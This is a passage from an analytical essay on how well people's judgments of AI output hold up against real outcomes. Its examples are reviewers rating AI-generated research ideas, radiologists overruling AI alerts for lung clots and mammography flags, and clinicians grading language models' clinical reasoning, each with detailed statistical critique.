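In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea on a topic they knew. The AI had generated 24 of the ideas and experts the other 19. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

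| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the research was done, and lower on all four afterward. On effectiveness, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas' by 0.05, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003).

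The human ideas' final lead is much less certain. It is not statistically significant on any measure when each idea is one data point. Counting every review as a separate data point makes it significant on most measures, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the rest gave personal reasons. If some of them actually quit because they had come to doubt their ideas, the completed projects would make the ideas look better than they were.

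### Did higher-scored ideas do better?

The averages suggest that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas as a group. An overseer choosing which ideas to fund also needs the scores to separate good ideas from bad ones within a group, and here they did very little. Si and colleagues report these correlations between the scores before and after:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −.02 | −.08 |
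| Excitement | −.32 | .21 |
| Effectiveness | .17 | .02 |
| Overall | −.09 | .16 |

With so few ideas, all of these correlations are compatible with zero. The true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could plausibly be anywhere from −.25 to .54. If it is .17, as measured, then of two AI ideas, the one with the higher early score would turn out more effective about 55% of the time. If the −.32 for excitement is not due to chance, AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting.

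The correlations are weak partly because the first reviewers disagreed so much. Individual scores for the expected effectiveness of human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.76, and each idea had only two to four reviews. If the scores had nothing to do with which idea a reviewer was reading, the ideas' average scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.15, and the actual figure was 1.14. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand show the same pattern (1.03 expected, 0.99 observed). Only the average scores for the agent's own top choices varied more than they would from disagreement alone (1.08 expected, 1.23 observed).

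Within most of the groups, the reviewers hardly agreed on which ideas would work, so even a perfect measure of the outcome would have correlated only weakly with their average scores. The forecasting raters' averages, by contrast, were fairly consistent but mostly measured something other than accuracy.

The first study's own check on reviewer agreement supports the same conclusion. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% expected from guessing. For finished papers submitted to a major AI conference, agreement on the same measure was 72%.

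### What the first reviewers missed

Proposals have no results, so some of the first reviewers assumed success. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another said the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and described how good the paper would be if the experiments worked. Such a score measures how interesting a success would be, with little allowance for how likely it is. In the second round, almost all the reviewers considered the results. One marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy.

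The second group also examined the experiments much more closely. They complained about missing comparisons with established methods, measures that did not match those in earlier work, and methods that needed too much computing. Some of these faults could have been found in the original proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that the researcher carrying it out said did not exist, and another relied on datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. Other complaints, such as too little discussion of the results, were about the paper and may not reflect badly on the idea.

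Several AI proposals also included more work than anyone could finish in the time available. Six of them called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, a planned study with native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement scores. When Si and colleagues excluded all six, scores for the AI ideas still fell much more than scores for the human ideas.

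Reviewers may have overrated the AI ideas in particular because of how the agent chose them. Si and colleagues had selected its ranking method because it was good at telling which papers a conference had accepted, which it did 71% of the time. The agent's top choices were therefore proposals that a model of reviewers' tastes favoured, and no one had tested whether they would work. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer than the human ones, which may have impressed reviewers as length had impressed the forecasting raters. The study did not test either explanation.

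A smaller experiment also suggests that untested ideas can be persuasive on paper. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared each of 26 research ideas, as its authors had carried it out, with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases. Nobody ran the rewrites, so some of those ten might have been better.

### Is a second opinion an outcome?

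Both the earlier and later scores are human judgments, which is less of a problem for effectiveness than for the other measures. The second reviewers no longer had to guess whether a method would work, because they had experimental results, and the review form tied each score to what those results showed. A 3 meant that the method was mostly on a par with existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results. The AI ideas averaged 4.13, between the two. Reviewers could still misread a results table or be too hard on a badly written paper.

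Poor execution of the AI ideas is a possible but unconvincing explanation. Reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for how faithfully they followed the proposal, although people assigned AI ideas spent less time on average than those assigned human ideas (94 hours against 113).

The objection is much stronger for novelty. Whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works, yet ideas that lost points for effectiveness tended to lose points for novelty too (r = .43). Novelty scores might fall for legitimate reasons, since a full paper gives a reviewer more to compare with earlier work, and the second group of reviewers could count work that had appeared since the first round. But outcome bias would produce the same pattern, because disappointing results would make an idea seem less original. Part of the fall in novelty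 scores may therefore be a mistake by the second group.

### How much could be regression to the mean?

A group that scores unusually high has probably had some good luck, so it will tend to score lower the next time, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The AI ideas started higher, so some of their larger fall would have happened even if carrying them out had revealed nothing.

The first study's full set of ideas allows a rough estimate of this effect. Because the assignment was random, the ideas that researchers carried out should have been typical of the full set, apart from chance differences. The table shows the lead of AI ideas over human ideas. The first column uses the average of the two AI sets.

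| AI lead | Full set, before | Ideas carried out, before | Ideas carried out, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | 0.76 | 1.25 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 0.43 | 1.17 | −0.66 |
| Overall | 0.39 | 0.79 | −0.56 |

On effectiveness, the AI ideas that researchers carried out had a lead of 1.17, compared with 0.43 in the full set. The extra 0.74 looks like chance, and because the reviewers agreed so little, most of it would probably have disappeared if new reviewers had read the same proposals. The total swing against the AI ideas was 1.83, so this regression to the mean explains about two-fifths of it and leaves about 1.1 points. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.55, which makes the remainder borderline statistically significant.

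The lead of 0.43 in the full set was not statistically significant, so it might also have been luck. Regression to the mean would then explain why the whole 1.17 lead disappeared, leaving only the final human lead of 0.66, which is also not significant. The effectiveness scores alone can't rule this out.

But it doesn't work for novelty. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in the full set, and the ideas that researchers carried out were typical of that set, but the lead still disappeared after the research was done, with a swing of 1.04 points. Unfortunately, novelty is also the measure whose later score is least like an outcome.

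Reviewers therefore probably overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and the best estimate of how much they did so on effectiveness is closer to one point than two. The study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. Regression to the mean is a weak defense of the reviewers, because scores regress this strongly only when they are very noisy. An overseer who funded the highest-scoring proposals would have been disappointed for the same reason.

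### Experts choosing between two ideas

A second study used benchmark results, rather than later reviewers' judgments, as the outcome. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared and removed the results from their descriptions. They counted the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one, with at least three benchmarks per pair. They asked 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, to pick the winners of 45 pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each choice.

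The five experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 35% and 63%. Using only the best expert on each topic would have raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their results on the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts also shared a tendency to be misled by mathematically complex methods that didn't work.

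Wen and colleagues compared the experts with a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search tool for older papers. It chose correctly for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), and for 77% of a larger test set of 1,585 pairs. The model got seven more pairs right than the experts did, which could be due to chance. But it also faced a stricter test, because its answer counted only if it picked the same method when the order was reversed. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, compared with 50% for people, who saw each pair once.

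Published papers are a skewed sample because failed ideas often go unpublished, so Wen and colleagues also used the unpublished projects from Si's research. They compared each new idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on, which gave 33 pairs with a clear winner on the benchmarks. Their system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6%), though the plausible range is 47% to 78%. They don't report how well the original reviewers' scores would have predicted the same winners. That comparison would answer the objection that the later scores were only opinions.

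Later work has strengthened the AI side of the comparison. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. Their best model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5, which had no special training. On Wen's larger test set, the best small model scored 67.5%. Outside NLP, the best small model scored only 49%, under the same rule by which guessing scores 25%. The study included no human experts.

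### What has changed with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so the quality of its ideas is weak evidence of what current models can do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had 20 models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, and a program scored the results on data the participants had not seen. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best expert attempts using less than half the computing time, although the size of its advantage is uncertain. The models could learn from each experiment before designing the next, which is easier than writing one proposal for a stranger to carry out.

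If AI ideas have improved this much, reviewers may no longer overrate them, and may even underrate them. But there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at predicting from a proposal whether an idea will work.

The newer models are not reliable judges of their own ideas either. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, propose 415 small experiments in sets of five and rank each set. Other AI agents then attempted all of them, so the low-ranked experiments had outcomes too. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment the model wrote down first worked about as well. AI systems also judged the experiments' value after seeing the results, so outcome bias could have affected their verdicts.

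The models did better at predicting results. When Kanke asked them for the probability that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set in advance, their average Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such experiments passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how much better such predictions could get. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same project. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. They reran 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment doesn't always give the same result. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures.

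## Radiologists who overrule AI: lung clots and breast screening

In medicine, unlike in forecasting, a verdict can change the outcome. When a radiologist decides that a patient has a blood clot, doctors treat the patient, and the treatment affects almost any outcome an auditor might later use.

### An AI alert for lung clots

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and it kills an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 Americans a year. When doctors suspect an embolism, they order a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels look white. A radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for the dark gaps that a clot leaves.

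*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 117,063 of these scans, read by 389 radiologists in one US hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. If the tool finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. If it finds none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist signs the final report, which may contradict the AI in either direction.

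For the median radiologist, 99.7% of the AI's alerts arrived after they had already opened the scan, so the tool works more like a second opinion than a way of sorting the queue. The study uses the signed report as the radiologist's verdict, so a radiologist who overlooked a clot, saw the alert and corrected the draft counts as having agreed with the AI. The overrides therefore include only the disagreements that remained when the report was signed, and we can't tell from the records how accurate the radiologists would have been alone.

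AI verdicts exist for 53,880 of the scans. The published percentages work out to roughly these numbers:

| | Radiologist finds a clot | Radiologist finds none |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds a clot | 4,810 | 940 |
| AI finds none | 850 | 47,290 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative findings more readily, but the table shows that radiologists overruled about as many positive findings as negative ones. The percentages differ mainly because the AI reports no clot about eight times as often as it reports one.

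The agreement rates also can't show who was right. If the radiologists were always right, the table describes an AI that caught 85% of clots and correctly cleared 98% of the other scans. If the AI was always right, the radiologists rejected 16% of the real clots it found and diagnosed 850 that didn't exist.

The trend over time is just as ambiguous. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the alerts were usually right. They may also have checked less carefully, which researchers call *automation bias*, or worried about being blamed for ignoring an alert. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need to know whether the extra findings that radiologists came to accept were real clots.

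Radiologists also differed from one another. Those at the 95th percentile for scepticism rejected about 65% of the AI's positive findings at the start, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five, while the median rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero. Some of this spread is noise, because some radiologists read very few scans. Among the quarter who read the fewest, the median was seven scans, which would include about one positive finding from the AI, and a rejection rate based on one finding can only be 0% or 100%.

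### Patients who had a second scan

To see how the disagreements turned out, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for repeat scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI verdict, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the repeat scans.

That sounds as though the radiologists were wrong more often than not. But the percentages and test statistics in the paper imply that this group had only 48 patients, and that the group with rejected AI findings had 26:

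| Who found a clot on the first scan | Patients | Second scan: both find one | Second scan: only the radiologist does | Second scan: neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist | 48 | 7 | 15 | 26 |
| Only the AI | 26 | 8 | 1 | 17 |

With 48 patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 67%. A larger sample wouldn't help much, because a clear second scan can follow either a correct or a mistaken diagnosis. Patients diagnosed with a clot normally get blood thinners, which stop it growing while the body breaks it down, so doctors hope to see a clear scan a few weeks later even when the clot was real.

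For comparison, when the study's radiologist and AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of the repeat scans. Hardly anyone would conclude that both had been wrong about most of the other patients.

Patients who have a second scan are also not typical, because doctors usually order one when someone hasn't recovered or the first result left them unsure. About 9% of patients with a radiologist-only diagnosis had a second scan, compared with 3.5% of those in whom neither the radiologist nor the AI had found anything. The 54% figure leaves out the other 91% of patients with a radiologist-only diagnosis. Among patients whose AI findings were rejected, second scans also miss anyone who died of an overlooked clot before having one.

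The rejected AI findings are also hard to interpret. On the second scan, radiologists found a clot in nine of the 26 patients, but some of those clots may have formed after the first scan. In the other 17, the radiologist may have been right to reject the AI's finding, or a small clot may have dissolved without treatment. The second scan was also read by a radiologist and the same AI, so that reading could repeat an earlier mistake about an odd-looking vessel.

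### When the decision changes the outcome

The paper's data on deaths can't show whether particular overrides were right, because its tables compare only hospital-wide averages before and after the AI arrived. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, although this rise is more than five times its standard error. A change in the mix of patients may well explain the rise, since the later period included the Covid pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

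Another version of the study's abstract breaks down mortality by who reported a clot. Compared with patients in whom neither the radiologist nor the AI reported one, 30-day mortality was 3.4 percentage points higher when both did, 5.5 points higher when only the radiologist did, and 4.0 points higher when only the AI did. The higher mortality in the AI-only group may mean that radiologists were wrong to reject some of the AI's findings, but it could also arise if very sick patients are more likely both to have scans that the software misreads and to die of something else.

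Treatment makes these comparisons even harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates above 30% for untreated clots and below 10% for treated ones. Suppose the rates are exactly 30% and 10%, and no patients die of other causes. If radiologists correctly diagnose 100 clots that the AI missed, those patients are treated and about ten die. If radiologists also reject 100 of the AI's positive findings and are wrong about 33 of them, those 33 patients go untreated and about ten die. Both groups have about ten deaths, although the radiologists made no mistakes in the first group and 33 in the second.

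This problem differs from selective labels because every patient has an outcome, but only under the decision the radiologist made. To judge that decision, an auditor would need to know what would have happened to the same patient under the opposite one.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to get around this by using the fact that scans are assigned to radiologists almost at random. An auditor could take only the patients in whom the AI flagged a clot, and compare those whose radiologist was sceptical of the AI with those whose radiologist trusted it. If the radiologists were otherwise alike, any difference in deaths would come from the overrides.

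This takes a lot of patients. Suppose sceptical radiologists reject 30% of the AI's positive findings, trusting ones reject 10%, and half of the findings they disagree on are real clots. If leaving a clot untreated adds 20 percentage points to the risk of death, mortality would be about two points higher in the sceptical group (0.2 × 0.5 × 20). Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 3,000 patients in each group, and the study has about 5,700 in all. If only one in seven disputed findings is real, each group would need nearly 40,000.

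### Specialists in place of an outcome

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a review of 32,501 lung scans at Northwell Health. Chest specialists re-examined every scan on which the radiologist and Aidoc's AI tool had disagreed. They sided with the radiologist on 85.6% of the AI findings that the radiologist had rejected, which means they did not in about one in seven cases. They also sided with the radiologist on 89.8% of the clots that only the radiologist had reported.

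Treatment can't affect this test, because the image stays as it was on the day of the scan. The test provides the best evidence here that radiologists are usually right when they overrule the AI. But a second reading is an opinion from someone with similar training. If the specialists knew which reading was a colleague's, they may have leaned towards it.

Northwell also says that radiologists working with the AI found 99.2% of clots. That figure seems to leave out clots that both missed, because the specialists reviewed only disagreements. The radiologists wrongly rejected roughly 25 of the AI's 2,600 or so correct positive findings, a false rejection rate of about 1% (assuming that the findings they accepted were right). Their false approval rate for negative findings, the share of the AI's missed clots that they also missed, is unknown because the specialists did not review the roughly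 29,000 scans on which both found nothing. Estimating it would require re-reading some of those scans.

### Breast screening and the consensus panel

Breast screening has a more reliable outcome, because a biopsy soon after a mammogram shows whether a woman has a tumour, and the decision to call her back can't have caused the tumour. But only women who are called back have a biopsy.

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden, two radiologists and an AI program made by Lunit examined mammograms from 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests. They discussed 5,480 women and recalled 1,348. In an earlier analysis of the trial, one radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

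*Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports what Karin Dembrower's team found when they sorted the discussed women by who had flagged them. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
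| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled one in 22 of the women only the AI had flagged, and more than a fifth of those recalled had cancer. It recalled one in seven of the women a single radiologist had flagged, and about one in 29 of those had cancer. When both radiologists had flagged a mammogram and the AI hadn't, the panel recalled most of the women and found cancer in one of every 40.

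Dembrower's team think the panel trusted a colleague's flag more than the AI's. They also acknowledge another explanation, that the AI may respond to signs less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that sees nothing in the area the AI flagged may dismiss the flag without being biased against AI.

### Why the recalled women can't stand in for the rest

Of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the panel recalled 46, ten of whom (22%) had cancer, and dismissed 954. The 22% rate can't be assumed to apply to the dismissed women. If it did, the panel would have missed cancer in about 210 of them.

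But the panel chose those 46 women because their mammograms looked the most worrying. It missed no tumours if it chose perfectly, and about 210 if its choices were no better than random. In both cases, it would have recalled 4.6% of the women and found cancer in 22% of those recalled.

The yields also don't prove that the panel held the AI's flags to a stricter standard. The panel could recall every woman whose chance of cancer seems to be above 2%, whoever flagged her, and still get very different yields from the two groups. The AI's flags might include many false alarms, with a chance of cancer well below 1%, and a few mammograms that look alarming once someone points to the right spot, with an average chance of 22%. The radiologists' flags might be mostly borderline cases at 3% or 4%. A proper test would compare the recalled women with the least suspicious mammograms in each group, but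 average yields don't identify them.

This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because suspicion is usually a matter of degree. With so few recalls and such a high yield, the panel probably sent home some women who were more likely to have cancer than many of those it recalled on a radiologist's recommendation. The trial's published figures don't show how many.

Follow-up could show whether the panel's dismissals were correct. Dembrower's team planned to count *interval cancers*, meaning cancers found between one screening and the next, among the women the panel had dismissed, but doesn't appear to have published the count yet. The count would allow the dismissals to be checked against real outcomes, though imperfectly. A tumour that began growing after the mammogram would make a correct dismissal look wrong, and a very slow-growing one might not show up until years later.

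There is some evidence that panels send home women at higher risk, even when the flags come from colleagues. In a screening programme with 487,118 participants, two radiologists read every mammogram. Compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged, women whom the panel dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at a later screening.

Some interval cancers are also visible in advance. According to a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, an AI program used retrospectively on 3D screening mammograms located nearly a third of the interval cancers that followed. A flag would have helped those women only if someone had acted on it, and the Swedish panel acted on fewer than one in 20 of the flags from the AI alone.

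Some studies define their outcomes in a way that makes this problem impossible to detect. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* counts a woman as free of cancer if tests found none or if the panel recommended no further tests. Under that rule, dismissing an AI flag can never count as a mistake, so the panel's false rejection rate is zero by definition. The rule does less harm to the study's main measures, which were the number of cancers found and the share of referred and recalled women who had cancer.

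### How radiologists weigh an AI prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, so the diagnoses had no effect on the patients. Besides the X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

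The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%. The AI was not given that history, so the radiologists had useful information it lacked. The best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

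On average, the gains and losses from seeing the AI's prediction cancelled out. The prediction helped when the radiologist was unsure, or when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

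log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often the AI makes this prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. Someone who weighs everything correctly has b and d equal to 1, and measures the AI's evidence by what it adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was less than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. This mistake alone can't make anyone worse off, because it still moves them in the right direction, but not far enough.

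The harm came from a second mistake, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then makes a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the disease. If that prediction were independent evidence, it would raise the chance to 50%. But if the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, its prediction might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.25, which gives 24%. A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI half weight multiplies the odds by 2 (the square root of 4) and arrives at 33%, which is too high even though they gave the AI too little weight.

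Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. That would remove much of the human oversight that hospitals keep for safety, so it matters how the researchers decided which diagnoses were right. They asked five experienced chest radiologists for probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. The results held under several other standards, including one that kept only the clear cases. But if the five experts tended to make the same diagnostic errors as the participants, an AI that avoided those errors would have been marked wrong.

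They had good reasons for not using outcomes. Many chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only on imaging, in surgery or at an autopsy. When a test exists, whether the patient gets it depends on what the radiologist reported.

### When the AI is wrong

Other experiments do use outcomes by showing readers old scans from patients whose condition later became clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study from July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool.

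On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers paused on slightly fewer spots in those images, and for slightly less time, when they had the AI. However, readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, up from 21% without the AI.

So readers seem to have been misled by the absence of an alarm rather than by false alarms. Each alarm came with a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram with three false alarms, scored 35, 35 and 10, the number of readers who wrongly marked something suspicious fell from six to two.

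A simpler explanation for both results is that the readers recalled fewer women the second time. That would lower their detection of the missed cancers and raise the share of normal mammograms they cleared. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI correctly flagged would help to settle this. The size of the drop also wouldn't apply in a clinic, since two-thirds of these women had cancer and the AI was wrong about nearly half of them.

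Wrong AI results, invented for an experiment, misled five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On four X-rays with tumours, they missed 3% of the tumours without an AI result and between 21% and 33% when the supposed AI later called the X-rays normal. On eight healthy X-rays, they ordered unnecessary follow-up 51% of the time without an AI result and at least 80% of the time when the AI called the X-rays abnormal. The supposed AI gave no scores, only the word "normal" or "abnormal".

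The radiologists in that experiment also accepted more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86%) than when they believed it would be deleted (80.5%). The difference is small and comes from a handful of people, but it gives some support to the idea that the fall in rejected lung-clot findings, from 30% to 12%, had to do with blame.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which a South Korean team gave ten readers a language model's advice on 100 chest cases. The team suggests that expertise may protect readers against explanations that are persuasive but wrong.

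If people look less carefully because an AI has flagged nothing, the most dangerous errors will be those where the radiologist and the AI both miss a problem. Because they agree, the case never reaches a consensus panel or a review like Northwell's. A hospital could look for these errors by having specialists re-read a random sample of the scans on which both found nothing, without telling them what the first readers had concluded. If one such scan in 200 contained a missed clot, re-reading 1,000 would turn up about five.

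## Physicians who grade the written reasoning of language models

A radiologist can check an AI's verdict against the scan. Language models also write out the reasons for their verdicts, and physicians can grade those reasons for accuracy, logic and safety. If good grades tended to accompany correct predictions, a hospital could use the grades to decide which advice to trust before the patient's outcome was known.

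In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had five clinicians score language models' reasoning from 1 to 5 for patients whose outcomes were on record. The models predicted whether patients at a Boston hospital would die during their stay, and whether they would be readmitted or die within 30 days of leaving. They worked from either tables of vital signs and other measurements or the discharge summary that doctors write at the end of a stay.

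Zhu and colleagues measured the predictions by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gave a higher probability of readmission to a random patient who was readmitted than to a random patient who wasn't. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Task | Clinicians' score for accuracy and safety | AUROC of a leading model |
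|---|---|---|
| Death, from structured records | 3.41 | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Death, from discharge summaries | 4.30 | 97.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Readmission, from structured records | 3.60 | 65.7% (GPT-5) |
| Readmission, from discharge summaries | 2.80 | 87.6% (o3-mini-high) |

When the models predicted deaths, the clinicians gave higher scores where the models did better. This was an easy test, because doctors write the summary after the patient has died, and it contains many clues even with words like "deceased" removed. Predicting readmission requires a real forecast, and there the clinicians preferred the reasoning from structured records, even though the models predicted much better from summaries.

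### What the task averages hide

The clinicians graded whichever language model had predicted best on each task, so they were comparing different models as well as different records. For readmission from summaries, that model was o3-mini-high. For the structured records, the graded model may not have been the one in the table.

The samples were also small. Zhu and colleagues drew 25 cases per task, and each clinician graded five of them. The paper reports kappas from 0.26 to 0.79 for agreement between clinicians, which can be measured only if at least two clinicians graded the same case. The published averages also can't come from 25 whole-number scores. The readmission summaries averaged 3.93 for completeness, which would require 25 scores to total 98.25. The averages are consistent with 15 scores for the summaries and 20 for the structured records. With those numbers, the gap between 3.60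 and 2.80 is about 1.7 times its standard error, and even with 25 scores each it would be only about twice.

The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that averages for whole tasks can't show whether the better-graded reasoning within a task came with the better predictions. Clinicians might be excellent at spotting bad reasoning and still give the summaries a lower average, because a mistake about a written story is easier to notice than a mistake about a table of numbers. Finding out would require comparing grades with predictions case by case.

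Such a comparison would not be an outcome audit here, because Zhu and colleagues showed the clinicians the true outcome along with the reasoning. Outcome bias could therefore have affected every score.

The graders also saw many wrong predictions. Across the 100 cases, the models predicted death or readmission for 75 patients, but only 15 of them died or were readmitted. A model can make this many false predictions and still have a high AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. For example, a model that gives every returning patient a 90% chance of readmission and everyone else 70% has a perfect AUROC, but a 50% cut-off produces a false alarm for every patient who stays well. A clinician who knows that a patient stayed well may reasonably mark down a confident argument that the patient would be readmitted, and AUROC does not measure that fault.

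Outcome bias could explain a pattern in the errors that the clinicians recorded on their checklist. They found factual errors, such as an invented illness, in 28% of the 60 false alarms and in none of the 39 correct predictions. A patient's outcome doesn't change whether a statement about their record is true, but the clinicians may have checked the facts more carefully once they knew that the prediction was wrong. It is also possible that invented illnesses caused the false alarms. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the models' missed cases come from flawed logic, but they had only one missed case.

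### Fewer errors in the notes, and similar patients

A larger body of evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. When the signal is red, the clinician must look at the advice but doesn't have to follow it.

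*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. A group of 108 physicians, who didn't know that the study involved AI, graded a sample of 5,666 visit records. They graded the clinicians' work rather than the model's reasoning, so the study tests whether physicians' verdicts on written records match what happens to patients.

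The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When Penda phoned the patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = .234), and only about 39% of patients answered.

The patient results do not contradict the physicians' grades. The fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a relative drop of 12%, close to the drop in treatment errors, but the study was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

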